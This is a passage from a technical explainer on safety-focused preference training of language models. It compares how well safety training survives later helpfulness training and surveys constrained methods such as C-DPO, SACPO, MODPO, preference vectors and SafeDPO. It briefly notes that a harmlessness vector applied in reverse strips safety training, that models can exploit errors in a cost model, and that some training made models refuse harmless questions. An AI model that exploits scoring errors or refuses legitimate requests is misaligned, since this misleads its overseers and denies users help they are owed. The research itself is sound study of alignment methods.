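The value of 1.05 means Qwen became slightly safer during helpfulness training, but the uncertainty is wide enough that this could be noise. Both helpfulness averages are also statistically compatible with zero.

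These runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. When Plaut quadrupled the rank, which allows more complex changes, safety persistence was 0.80 at the lower β and 0.92 at the higher one.

### Why did safety last longer than helpfulness?

The penalty for moving away from the reference model does not seem to explain this result. It did favour staying safe during the later helpfulness training, because the reference was then the safety-trained model. But the penalty was just as strong during the earlier safety training, when it favoured staying close to the unsafe original, and the models still changed a great deal. It was also just as strong when helpfulness training came first, and safety training then removed nearly all of the difference that helpfulness training had made.

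The scores themselves suggest a simpler explanation. These are averages over the four models and both evaluators at β = 0.05:

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

Safety training made the models much less helpful, whether or not they had been through helpfulness training first. The low helpfulness persistence reflects this drop, not the loss of an earlier gain, because helpfulness training alone had not made the original models more helpful.

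Helpfulness training also had little effect when it came second. It raised the safety-trained models' helpfulness from 1.48 to 1.62, less than a fifth of the way back to the original score. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was ineffective in general but has not ruled this out. Plaut also hypothesises that safety training leaves a model close to a local optimum for helpfulness, where small changes to its behaviour no longer help much.

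The required 2-point score gap may also have protected cautious behaviour. Offering the user clear options typically scores 2 out of 3 for helpfulness, and an attempt that scores 2 can't be the losing response in a helpfulness pair, because no other attempt can beat it by 2 points. An unsafe completion, however, can easily lose a safety pair. The gap can only be part of the explanation, because the safety-trained models averaged 1.48 for helpfulness, so many of their attempts must have scored below 2.

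### Does the order matter?

Training on safety first or helpfulness first produced similar models. Safety first gave scores of 2.24 and 1.62, and helpfulness first gave 2.13 and 1.58. Training on both at once gave similar results.

Theory predicts that order should not matter. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, proved this for their method, SACPO, which deliberately trains in stages. If each stage reaches its exact optimum, the final model is

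$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{safe}}(x,y)}{\beta_{\text{safe}}}\right) \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{help}}(x,y)}{\beta_{\text{help}}}\right)$$

Each stage multiplies the previous model's probabilities by its own factor, and the order of multiplication makes no difference. Helpfulness training can still cancel the effect of safety training. If safety training multiplies the odds of a cautious response by 20 and helpfulness training divides them by 20, the odds return to their original value.

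Wachi and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on safety and helpfulness in both orders, with β = 0.01 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the responses with those of the original SFT model. With safety first, the trained model won 80.7% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 67.2% on helpfulness. With helpfulness first, it won 79.3% and 62.7%. Yet Plaut's formula gives a safety persistence of 0.99 and a helpfulness persistence of only 0.12 for these runs. Safety training had the larger influence, probably in part because its penalty was ten times weaker.

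Plaut's asymmetry may have a similar cause, although Plaut used the same β for both goals. If order made no difference and every model lay on one straight line between the safety-only and helpfulness-only models, the two persistence values would add up to 1. Plaut's pairs add up to 0.95 and 0.88. So the results probably reflect how strongly each kind of training changed the models more than whether safety is harder to unlearn than helpfulness. Stronger helpfulness training could have given a very different result.

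### The trade-off between safety and helpfulness

Plaut compared each trained model with its original version and found that, across all the training set-ups, models that gained more safety tended to lose more helpfulness (linear fit, R² = 0.77). The scoring system does not force this trade-off. Safety and helpfulness were almost uncorrelated in the training data (R² = 0.01), and GPT-5.1 did well on both, averaging 2.35 for safety and 2.54 for helpfulness.

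Training on both goals at once did not avoid the trade-off either, and the result fell near the same line. Plaut suggests that the cause could be a limitation of DPO, a shortage of data or a real tension between the goals. There were only 2,093 or 3,580 joint pairs, depending on the evaluator, compared with more than 10,000 for each goal alone. Plaut made three passes over the joint data instead of one, but this added no new examples.

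The score gap may have caused a problem here too. An ideal attempt averages 3, so it can only be paired with an attempt that averages 1 or less. An outright refusal typically averages 1.5 and an unsafe completion 1.5 to 2, so neither can be the losing response in a joint pair. The models therefore rarely, if ever, learned directly from the joint data that careful, successful work was better than refusing or rushing ahead.

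### Caution is not the same as refusal

Most ToolEmu tasks are legitimate requests that carry some risk. In one, the user reports a fire and asks the agent to send the most suitable firefighting unit, so refusing could be among the least safe responses. In another, the user asks for help freeing disk space, and the agent must infer that it should not delete important files. The benchmark includes some harmful requests, but the average safety score mostly reflects how carefully an agent acts on acceptable ones.

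A model could therefore keep checking before it acts but become more willing to explain how to make a weapon, and that change would barely show up in Plaut's experiment. This is why Plaut presents the work as "a new axis of analysis, not as a contradiction of prior work" on chat models. The chat studies also usually began with models that already refused harmful requests, whereas Plaut had to train the safe behaviour first.

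The experiment also covers only one benchmark and one training method, and its models have at most 14 billion parameters and were well behind the state of the art. Plaut did not have enough memory to update all of a model's weights. The safety training came immediately before the helpfulness training and used the same 72 tasks, so the results may not apply when a developer trains a model for safety earlier and with different data.

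### The same sequence in chat models

Several studies have trained chat models with DPO on safety and then on helpfulness. Wachi and colleagues tried four penalty strengths for the helpfulness stage. Before that stage, the safety-trained model beat the SFT model on harmlessness in 81.1% of comparisons. Afterward, it won between 69.6% and 80.7%, depending on the penalty. The weakest penalty produced the lowest harmlessness win rate and also reduced the helpfulness win rate to 42.8%, below the SFT model's level.

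In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) found that how well safety training survived depended on the dataset. They used Llama 3.1 8B and measured the share of held-out pairs on which training had shifted the model towards the preferred response, with 50% meaning no overall shift. For the harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF, this share was 67.0% after harmlessness training and fell to 61.4% after later helpfulness training. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it was 95.6% before helpfulness training and 95.9% after.

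The PKU result is less reassuring than it looks because the helpfulness stage was itself reinforcing safety. Most of the preferred responses in the helpfulness data were benign, so helpfulness training alone raised the harmlessness figure to 73.5%. On HH-RLHF, where helpfulness training alone lowered the figure to 41.1%, the later helpfulness stage reversed some of the gain from safety training.

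Bhandari and colleagues also checked whether the safety and helpfulness objectives pushed the weights in opposite directions. The gradients were almost at right angles in every run, so direct opposition is unlikely to explain the loss of refusals. Gradual drift and differences in the strength of the training signal fit the evidence better.

Their test used fixed responses, however, and a model can improve on such a test without changing what it writes. For example, *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes DPO training on pairs that favoured the model's own refusals over its harmful answers. The training metrics were nearly perfect, but the model still refused none of 16 harmful requests held out from training.

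In *Sequential Preference Optimization*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared plain DPO with a version that gives less weight to pairs that conflict with the earlier training. They trained Llama 2 7B on harmlessness and then on helpfulness. GPT-4 preferred the modified version's responses over plain DPO's about 76% of the time on harmlessness, and 53% to 56% of the time on helpfulness. Plain DPO therefore preserved less harmlessness than the modified version, and its responses were no more helpful.

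Reversing the order could be just as damaging. Lou and colleagues added refusals to the harmlessness data and trained on it after helpfulness training. After one pass, the model trained with plain DPO refused 62.5% of 200 harmless questions, while the model trained with a modified version of DPO refused none.

*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest loss of safety. A Llama 3 model gave harmless responses to 46.7% of harmful requests after SFT and 90.4% after safety-only DPO. A model trained on harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness did so for only 51.9%. The truthfulness stage may have caused some of the loss, and the two runs may not have used the same safety pairs.

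Applying Plaut's formula to the chat results gives a rough comparison:

| Study | Safety measure | Safety persistence | Helpfulness persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachi and colleagues | Win rate against the SFT model | 0.64 to 0.99 | 0.12 to 0.67 |
| Bhandari and colleagues, HH-RLHF | Shift towards preferred responses | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Bhandari and colleagues, PKU-SafeRLHF | Shift towards preferred responses | 1.01 | 0.38 |
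| Huang and colleagues | Harmless responses to harmful requests | 0.36 | – |

The measures differ, and Wachi and colleagues varied β, so small differences between rows mean little. But the lowest value comes from the test closest to measuring refusals, in a study where helpfulness training clearly worked. On its own, that training raised the helpfulness win rate from 50% to 68.3%. Helpfulness training produced no such gain in Plaut's experiment, which may be why so much of the safety training survived there.

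## How can a cost term be added to direct preference training?

Training on helpful-only labels can weaken refusals because the loss has no term for harm, so an obvious remedy is to add one. Most attempts start from a problem Dai and colleagues posed in 2023, which is to make the model as helpful as possible while keeping the harmfulness of its responses below a limit. Their method, Safe RLHF, uses PPO and two scoring networks. DPO-based versions take less compute, but some still need one or both networks.

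### Helpfulness under a limit on harm

Dai and colleagues first wrote the limit in its strictest form, which requires every response to every prompt to have a cost of zero or below. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. With the usual penalty for leaving the reference model, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le C$$

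Here $r$ is the reward model's score for helpfulness and $c$ is the cost model's score for harm. Both scores are averaged over the prompts and the language model's own responses. $C$ is the limit on the average harm score. It is normally zero, where the cost model divides safe responses from unsafe ones, but a developer can set it lower to leave a margin.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to replace the limit with a price on harm, known as a Lagrange multiplier and written $\lambda$. The model then trains on a combined reward:

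$$r_\lambda(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)$$

If $\lambda$ is too low, the average cost stays above the limit. If it is too high, the model gives up more helpfulness than it needs to. The developer therefore measures the average cost from time to time and adjusts the price:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\big(\text{average cost} - C\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size, and $\lambda$ cannot go below zero. With $\alpha = 0.04$ and an average cost five points over the limit, $\lambda$ rises by 0.2. It keeps rising while the average cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for multimodal models, updates the logarithm of $\lambda$, which keeps $\lambda$ positive, and estimates the average cost from a moving average of recent scores.

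In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) show that raising the cost weight $\lambda$ never raises the ideal model's average cost. As $\lambda$ rises, the average cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost among the model's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by $\beta$. Changing $\lambda$ therefore has the most effect when a model gives both safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt. If the model would meet the cost limit without a penalty, the right $\lambda$ is zero. Otherwise, the right $\lambda$ brings the average cost exactly to the limit. This holds as long as some model could keep its average cost below the limit, and Wachi and colleagues point out that a model that declines anything risky usually would.

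Agnihotri (2025) notes in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* that, in practice, methods of this kind often oscillate or satisfy their constraints only weakly. One likely reason is that $\lambda$ keeps rising until the measured cost drops below the limit, and by then it may be too high.

### Where the preference flips

Take the earlier request for help returning worn shoes for a refund. Suppose the two responses have these scores:

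| Response | Reward | Cost | Combined reward, λ = 0.4 | Combined reward, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to disguise the wear | 3 | 2 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Declines and suggests selling the shoes | 1 | −2 | 1.8 | 3 |

At $\lambda = 0.4$ the deceptive answer still wins, and at $\lambda = 1$ the refusal wins. The preference flips where the two combined rewards are equal, which is at the gap in reward divided by the gap in cost:

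$$\lambda_{\text{flip}} = \frac{3 - 1}{2 - (-2)} = 0.5$$

The weight on harm needed to change which response is preferred varies by pair. A response that is slightly more helpful but much more harmful loses even at a low weight, while one that is far more helpful and only slightly more harmful can keep winning at a high weight. A response that is both more helpful and safer wins at any weight.

### C-DPO: relabel, train, adjust the price

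Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, apply this calculation to a whole dataset. For a fixed $\lambda$, the ideal model has the same form as in the DPO derivation, with the combined reward in place of the ordinary one:

$$\pi^*_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

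The DPO loss therefore still works, provided the labels follow the combined reward. Their method, constrained DPO (C-DPO), has these steps:

1. Score every response in the dataset once with a reward model and a cost model.
2. For the current $\lambda$, compute the combined reward and mark the higher-scoring response in each pair as the winner.
3. Run DPO on the relabelled pairs, with the SFT model as the reference.
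4. Sample four responses to each of 1,000 prompts from the trained model and average their costs.
5. Raise $\lambda$ if the average is above the limit, lower it if the average is below, and return to step 2.

After 15 rounds, the algorithm keeps the model with the highest reward among those that met the limit. Liu and colleagues set the limit to zero and started $\lambda$ at 0.5, and $\lambda$ settled near 0.4. Training fit on one 40 GB graphics processor.

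Step 2 departs from the theory because the proof assumes that labels are drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry model. At $\lambda = 0.4$, that model would label the deceptive shoe answer as preferred about 60% of the time. C-DPO instead always labels the higher-scoring response as preferred, however small the gap. Relabelling also cannot add a refusal to a pair that has none. If both responses explain how to commit a crime, the preferred one is harmful at every value of $\lambda$.

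Liu and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B with 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails, sampling five responses to each. The plain DPO model learned from labels based only on the reward model, so it is an example of helpful-only training. Beaver-v1 is the model from the first round of Safe RLHF. The ± figures show how widely individual responses varied.

| Model | Reward (higher is more helpful) | Cost (lower is safer) |
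|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.78 ± 7.07 | 10.63 ± 19.72 |
| Plain DPO | 6.16 ± 6.15 | 12.45 ± 18.63 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 ± 5.59 | −0.58 ± 16.70 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 ± 5.79 | −9.47 ± 12.41 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 ± 6.01 | −11.64 ± 10.14 |

Plain DPO had both the highest reward and the highest cost. With $\lambda = 0.4$, C-DPO kept about 57% of plain DPO's gain in reward over the SFT model and brought the average cost just under the limit. With $\lambda = 1$, its cost was close to Beaver-v1's and its reward was 2.5 points higher.

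This comparison doesn't show that DPO handles the constraint better than PPO. Liu and colleagues downloaded Beaver-v1, which was trained from the original LLaMA, while they trained C-DPO from the newer Llama 2 after SFT on BeaverTails itself. They also used the same two scoring models to train and evaluate C-DPO, so any response that exploits an error in those models would improve its results.

### SACPO: helpfulness first, then safety

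SACPO, the two-stage method from Wachi and colleagues, avoids the combined reward by splitting the same ideal model into two factors, one for each stage:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \underbrace{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)}_{\text{result of helpfulness training, } \pi_{\text{help}}}\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{c(x,y)}{\beta/\lambda}\right)$$

The part over the brace is exactly what ideal helpfulness training produces. What remains has the form of another preference-training problem, in which $\pi_{\text{help}}$ is the reference model, low cost is the reward and the penalty strength is $\beta/\lambda$. DPO can solve that problem from safety labels alone:

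$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{help}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{help}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the safer response in each pair. Increasing the weight on harm weakens the penalty for deviating from the helpful model.

In the shoe example, suppose the SFT model is equally likely to give either response, and $\beta = 1$. Helpfulness training multiplies the odds of the deceptive answer by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. Safety training at $\lambda = 1$ multiplies them by $e^{-4}$, or about 0.018. The final odds are $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, the same as after training once on the combined rewards of 1 and 3.

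The change of reference model is essential. If the safety stage kept the original SFT model as its reference, its ideal solution would depend only on cost, and the helpfulness stage would have no effect on it.

Wachi and colleagues also derive limits on how far the final model can fall short of this ideal when the data are finite. These limits grow exponentially with the uncertainty about reward and safety and with any error in $\lambda$, both divided by $\beta$. A small $\beta$ therefore makes them much looser, and they are loosest for responses unlike those in the data.

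Splitting the problem into stages also means that the helpfulness and safety datasets don't need to share any prompts, and the stages can use different algorithms. Wachi and colleagues tried Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad rather than from pairs of responses. KTO for helpfulness followed by DPO for safety did well, but DPO for helpfulness followed by KTO for safety did much worse, and they could not identify why.

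In experiments on Alpaca-7B, SACPO with DPO in the safety stage beat the Safe RLHF models on both helpfulness and harmlessness, even though the later Safe RLHF models had extra rounds of data collection. This comparison is fairer than C-DPO's because both methods started from the same model. However, the harmlessness test had only 83 prompts, so a win rate near 80% has a standard error of about four percentage points.

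Wachi and colleagues measured helpfulness on 129 separate, harmless prompts. In early trials with dangerous prompts, GPT-4 had rated safety-trained models as more helpful than people did.

### Averaging weights instead of searching for λ

SACPO leaves open how to choose $\lambda$. Wachi and colleagues advise against updating it during training, as C-DPO does, because each update requires another training run and the measurements of safety are noisy. Their practical version, P-SACPO, deliberately sets $\lambda$ too high in the safety stage. This gives two models, one trained only for helpfulness and one that is more cautious than necessary. P-SACPO then averages their weights:

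$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = q\,\theta_{\text{cautious}} + (1 - q)\,\theta_{\text{help}}$$

Setting $q = 0$ gives the helpful model, and setting $q = 1$ gives the cautious one. Trying another value takes a simple calculation instead of a training run. Wachi and colleagues tested 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and got better results than by averaging a model trained only on helpfulness with one trained only on safety.

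Their theorem concerns multiplying probabilities, so it does not cover averaging the weights of neural networks. Averaging tends to work when the models are trained from the same starting point, as these are, but nothing guarantees that a merged model matches the ideal one for any value of $\lambda$. A developer would have to test refusals at each setting.

### MODPO: safety as a margin

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the helpfulness labels and changes the loss. Its method, multi-objective DPO (MODPO), weights helpfulness by $w_h$ and safety by $w_s$, with the two weights summing to one. The ratio $w_s/w_h$ serves as $\lambda$.

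By the DPO derivation, the ideal model's implicit reward equals the weighted sum $w_h r_h + w_s r_s$, apart from a term that cancels. Solving for the helpfulness reward $r_h$, which is what the labels record, and putting it into the Bradley-Terry model gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}{w_h} - \frac{w_s}{w_h}\big(r_s(x,y_w) - r_s(x,y_l)\big)\right)\right]$$

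The last term is the margin. It comes from a safety reward $r_s$ that a separate model learned beforehand, and it changes how much the language model learns from each pair. Suppose the weights are equal and the safety reward is the negative of the cost. In the shoe example, the deceptive answer is preferred for helpfulness, but its safety reward is four points lower than the refusal's. When training starts, that pair has a weight of about 0.018, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. If the labels had preferred the refusal, the weight would have been about 0.98.

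C-DPO at $\lambda = 1$ would reverse this pair's label. MODPO never reverses labels, so a pair with a harmful winner still pushes the model weakly towards harm, and the method depends on other labels that favour the safe response. In theory these exist, because a reward gap of two means that annotators would pick the refusal about 12% of the time, and those votes would be weighted heavily enough to outweigh the other 88%. When each pair has only one vote, the votes for refusal have to come from similar prompts.

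Zhou and colleagues compared MODPO with PPO on the same weighted rewards, using 10,000 BeaverTails examples and a range of weights. In a controlled test that used two existing reward models in place of human judges, MODPO's trade-offs were at least as good as PPO's. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness, while PPO did slightly better on harmlessness. The researchers suggest that PPO can easily learn to refuse, which earns a high safety score. MODPO also beat a plain weighted mixture of the two DPO losses, perhaps because training on the mixture uses two noisy sets of labels at once. Training one model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with PPO.

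MODPO produces a set of models that balance helpfulness and harmlessness differently, and the developer picks one. It has no limit on harm and no rule for adjusting the weights on the two objectives.

### Setting the balance after training

Liang and colleagues postpone the choice until all training is finished. They train four DPO models from the same SFT model: one on helpfulness labels, one on those labels with winners and losers swapped, and two more in the same way on safety labels. Subtracting the weights of each swapped model from those of its counterpart gives a "preference vector" for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Adding the vectors to the SFT model produces the final one:

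$$\theta = \theta_{\text{SFT}} + \eta_{\text{help}}\,\phi_{\text{help}} + \eta_{\text{safe}}\,\phi_{\text{safe}}$$

The coefficients $\eta$ set the balance, and changing them takes seconds. Liang and colleagues set both to 1. Their results for Llama 3.1 8B are below, alongside those for a DPO model trained on merged, safety-first labels.

| Method | Helpfulness (reward model) | Harmlessness (cost, sign reversed) | Helpfulness (GPT-4o) | Harmlessness (GPT-4o) | Training time |
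|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on merged labels | 0.72 | −0.45 | 5.60 | 6.53 | 1 hour |
| Preference vectors | 2.00 | 3.25 | 6.09 | 8.04 | 4 hours |
| Safe RLHF | 1.58 | 5.44 | 5.94 | 8.44 | 19 hours |

Preference vectors did better than merged-label DPO on every measure. They came closer than DPO did to Safe RLHF's harmlessness, and took about a fifth of Safe RLHF's training time. When people ranked responses from four methods, the preference-vector model had a much higher win rate than Safe RLHF on helpfulness (77.5% against 31.8%) and a similar one on harmlessness (52.2% against 55.0%).

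Without the swapped models, the harmlessness score for Llama 3.1 8B drops from 3.25 to 1.27. Liang and colleagues take this as evidence that the swapped models carry extra information. Consistent with this, the changes in weights are not exact opposites. But subtracting the swapped model also makes each vector roughly 1.8 times as long, if the changes it combines are of similar size, so some of the improvement may come just from taking a larger step.

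Adding vectors for other qualities can reduce the safety gain. When Liang and colleagues added vectors for emotional support and honesty to the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, its harmlessness score fell from 3.59 to 2.67, still well above the SFT model's −2.27. Applying the harmlessness vector with a negative coefficient makes the model more harmful, so anyone with the vector and the model's weights can remove the safety training as quickly as a developer can add it.

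A developer can also apply the penalty on harm without changing the model. Chittepu and colleagues sample several responses from an SFT model and return the one with the highest combined reward $r - \lambda c$. They find $\lambda$ by a quick search on a small set of prompts. For Llama 3.2 3B they found a value of 0.6. Lower values put the average cost above the limit, and higher values met the limit but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. When rated by the scoring models, the selected responses were more helpful than SafeDPO's and about as harmless, but Safe RLHF had the best balance of all the methods tested. GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed with $\lambda$, so the penalty had a clear effect only on the kind of score used to set it.

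### Which methods avoid a reward model?

| Method | Separate model of helpfulness | Separate model of harm | When the balance is set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Yes | Yes | Adjusted during training |
| C-DPO | Yes | Yes | Adjusted between DPO runs |
| MODPO, as used for safety | No | Yes | Before each run |
| SACPO | No | No | Before the second stage |
| P-SACPO | No | No | After training |
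| Preference vectors | No | No | After training |

C-DPO replaces the reinforcement learning in Safe RLHF but keeps the reward and cost models, so it gives up one of DPO's main benefits, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. MODPO needs a learned reward for every objective except the one whose labels it trains on. Developers can sometimes download suitable scoring models, as Liu and colleagues did, so the extra work may be small. But any mistake in the cost model, such as a low cost for a politely worded harmful answer, enters the training data or the loss.

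SACPO, P-SACPO and preference vectors can train a model without either network, but they don't enforce the original problem's limit $C$ on average cost. Although they can produce a range of models with little compute, choosing one that is safe enough requires measuring the harm in the models' responses. Wachi and colleagues used GPT-4 for this.

*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in principle, training can enforce a limit on harm without a fitted reward model. It gives two reinforcement learning algorithms that use human comparisons to adjust the penalty for harm, and proves that they converge to the best solution. Both algorithms treat the interaction as an open-ended sequence instead of a single response. This is a theoretical result for reinforcement learning, so it does not let DPO do the same.

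### What a limit on average harm allows

The main objection to all these methods is that a low average cost can hide severe failures. Suppose 90% of a model's responses have a cost of −4 and the other 10% have a cost of 36. The average is zero, so the model meets a limit of zero. A model whose every response had a cost of 0.1 would exceed that limit, even though none of its responses is seriously harmful.

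Very safe responses can offset harmful ones because the combined reward keeps rising as the cost falls below zero. The average cost also depends on the prompts, so if a developer adds ordinary questions with very safe answers to the test set, the model can give more harmful answers to other prompts and still pass.

At $\lambda = 0.4$, C-DPO's average cost was −0.58, which met the limit, but individual costs varied widely. If they followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 16.70, about 49% of the responses would have had a cost above zero. This estimate is rough because costs tend to cluster into a safe group and an unsafe one. In one published example, a user asked how to smuggle illegal goods across a border. The $\lambda = 0.4$ model gave instructions for choosing a route and hiding the goods, while the $\lambda = 1$ model described how to import goods legally. Liu and colleagues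 note that their objective puts little emphasis on the spread of costs.

A developer can set the limit well below zero, which leaves less room for harmful responses but still permits a few very bad ones. Researchers have proposed two changes that are more specific.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) accounts for uncertainty in the measured cost. Its method, HC-RLHF, trains a model with separate reward and cost models, then tests it on held-out data and accepts it only if it meets the safety limit with high probability. Safe RLHF has no such test. The test matters for models near the limit, such as C-DPO's at $\lambda = 0.4$, whose average cost was 0.58 below it. On 1,000 prompts with four responses each, that average would have a standard error of between 0.26 and 0.53, depending on how similar the responses to each prompt were. For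 95% confidence, the average would have to be between 0.43 and 0.87 below the limit, so whether this model meets that standard depends on the similarity of its responses.

Such a test makes a model less likely to pass by luck, but it still checks the average. With enough data, the example model with 10% severe failures could pass with high confidence if its other responses were slightly safer.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. Their method, RAD, builds on a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. When each model's responses are ranked from least to most costly, the trained model satisfies the condition if its cost at every rank, including the median and the worst 1%, is no higher than the reference model's. A few very costly responses would break the condition even if the average cost had fallen.

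Many pairs of models are not comparable in this way, since each is better at some ranks, so RAD relaxes the condition to

$$\int_0^1 \big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\theta(q)\big)_+\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

$Q(q)$ is the cost at rank $q$, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. The plus sign means negative differences count as zero. The formula therefore adds up the improvements and ignores the ranks where the trained model is worse, which brings back some of the original problem. If costs fell by 2 for 90% of the ranks and rose by 30 for the worst 10%, the total would be 1.8. The model would satisfy a requirement of 1 even though its average cost had gone up.

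RAD can reduce this problem by giving more weight to the highest-cost responses. If all the weight is on the worst 5%, for instance, only improvements among those responses count. Chittepu and colleagues prove that dominance under a given weighting guarantees an improvement in the matching measure of risk, so a developer could choose a stricter weighting for a medical assistant than for a general one. They report that RAD was about as helpful as Safe RLHF and produced more harmless responses, including on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests from outside the training data.

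Comparison with a reference model doesn't ensure safety, because a model can be safer than a harmful reference at every rank and still be harmful. RAD and HC-RLHF also depend on a cost model, so neither can detect a rare severe failure that the cost model scores as safe. Because RAD uses reinforcement learning, it loses much of DPO's simplicity. SafeDPO keeps DPO and restores the strict requirement that no response may be unsafe, which Dai and colleagues had relaxed.

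## Can relabelled pairs or a refusal term protect refusals?

If a dataset includes a safety label for each response, a developer can correct the preference pairs before running DPO, without assigning a numerical penalty to harm. The choice of correction greatly affects safety. In the SafeDPO paper, deleting every pair with an unsafe winner produced a model that responded safely to only 26.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. SafeDPO, which swaps the winner and loser in some of those pairs and adds a safety margin, reached 100%.

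### Deleting pairs with an unsafe winner

For DPO-SAFEBETTER, Kim and colleagues took the labels from their helpful-only run, removed every pair whose preferred response was unsafe, and ran DPO on the rest. Safe responses to XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts rose from 29 to 53. On the PKU test prompts, the filtered model was only about four points safer than the SFT model.

Deleting pairs whose labels favour a harmful answer stops the data from rewarding harm, but it does not discourage harmful answers the model already gives. In the worn-shoes example, the helpfulness label favours the answer that explains how to deceive the shop. Once that pair is deleted, neither response contributes to the loss. If the SFT model gave the deceptive answer half the time, the trained model may well do the same.

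Some pressure against harm remains. When the safe response in a pair was also the more helpful one, the pair stays in the dataset, and training makes the unsafe response less likely. This probably explains why the filtered model was slightly safer than the SFT model. But deletion removes the pairs in which helpfulness and safety conflict, so the model never learns how to resolve such conflicts.

Deleting suspect pairs should work better for a model that already refuses, because it only has to preserve those refusals. It prevented most of the harmful responses in Goodfire's OLMo 2 experiment, where the SFT model had already refused the requests. Kim and colleagues started from a model that gave unsafe responses about half the time, so preserving its behaviour was not enough.

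### From an infinite penalty to swapped labels

SafeDPO goes back to Dai and colleagues' strict limit, which allows no response to have a cost above zero. Kim and colleagues build the limit into the reward:

$$r_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } c(x,y) \le 0 \\ -\infty & \text{if } c(x,y) > 0 \end{cases}$$

They then put this reward into the usual formula for the optimal model:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

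The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the optimal model never gives an unsafe response. Among safe responses, the formula works as it does in ordinary DPO. The minus-infinity reward removes the sensitivity to $\beta$ that made refusals fragile under helpful-only labels. In the earlier example, a small reward advantage for compliance roughly halved the optimal refusal rate at $\beta = 0.1$. If every compliant answer is unsafe and so has a reward of minus infinity, the optimal refusal rate is 100% at any $\beta$.

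No one can observe $r_c$, but the Bradley-Terry model shows what labels it would produce. There are three cases:

- If both responses are safe, their rewards are unchanged and the helpfulness label stands.
- If only one is safe, the reward gap is infinite, so the safe response wins with probability 1. SafeDPO swaps the labels if the unsafe response was the winner.
- If both are unsafe, the gap is minus infinity minus minus infinity, which has no value. Kim and colleagues drop these pairs because the optimal model would never give either response.

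The rest is ordinary DPO on the edited pairs. It needs a helpfulness ranking and a safe-or-unsafe label for each response, but no reward model, cost model or fresh samples. Here is the rule applied to four pairs, two of which come from earlier examples:

| Request | More helpful response | Less helpful response | SafeDPO's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a weapon in Minecraft | Gives the recipe (safe) | Declines (safe) | Keeps the pair |
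| Bribe an official without leaving evidence | Warns against it and recommends a lawyer (safe) | Explains the bribe (unsafe) | Keeps the pair |
| Return worn shoes for a refund | Explains how to hide the wear (unsafe) | Declines and suggests selling them (safe) | Swaps winner and loser |
| Smuggle goods across a border | Gives a detailed plan (unsafe) | Gives a vague plan (unsafe) | Drops the pair |

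Deletion would keep the first two pairs and remove the other two. SafeDPO recovers the third, which now trains the model to prefer declining. The first pair still trains it to answer a harmless question.

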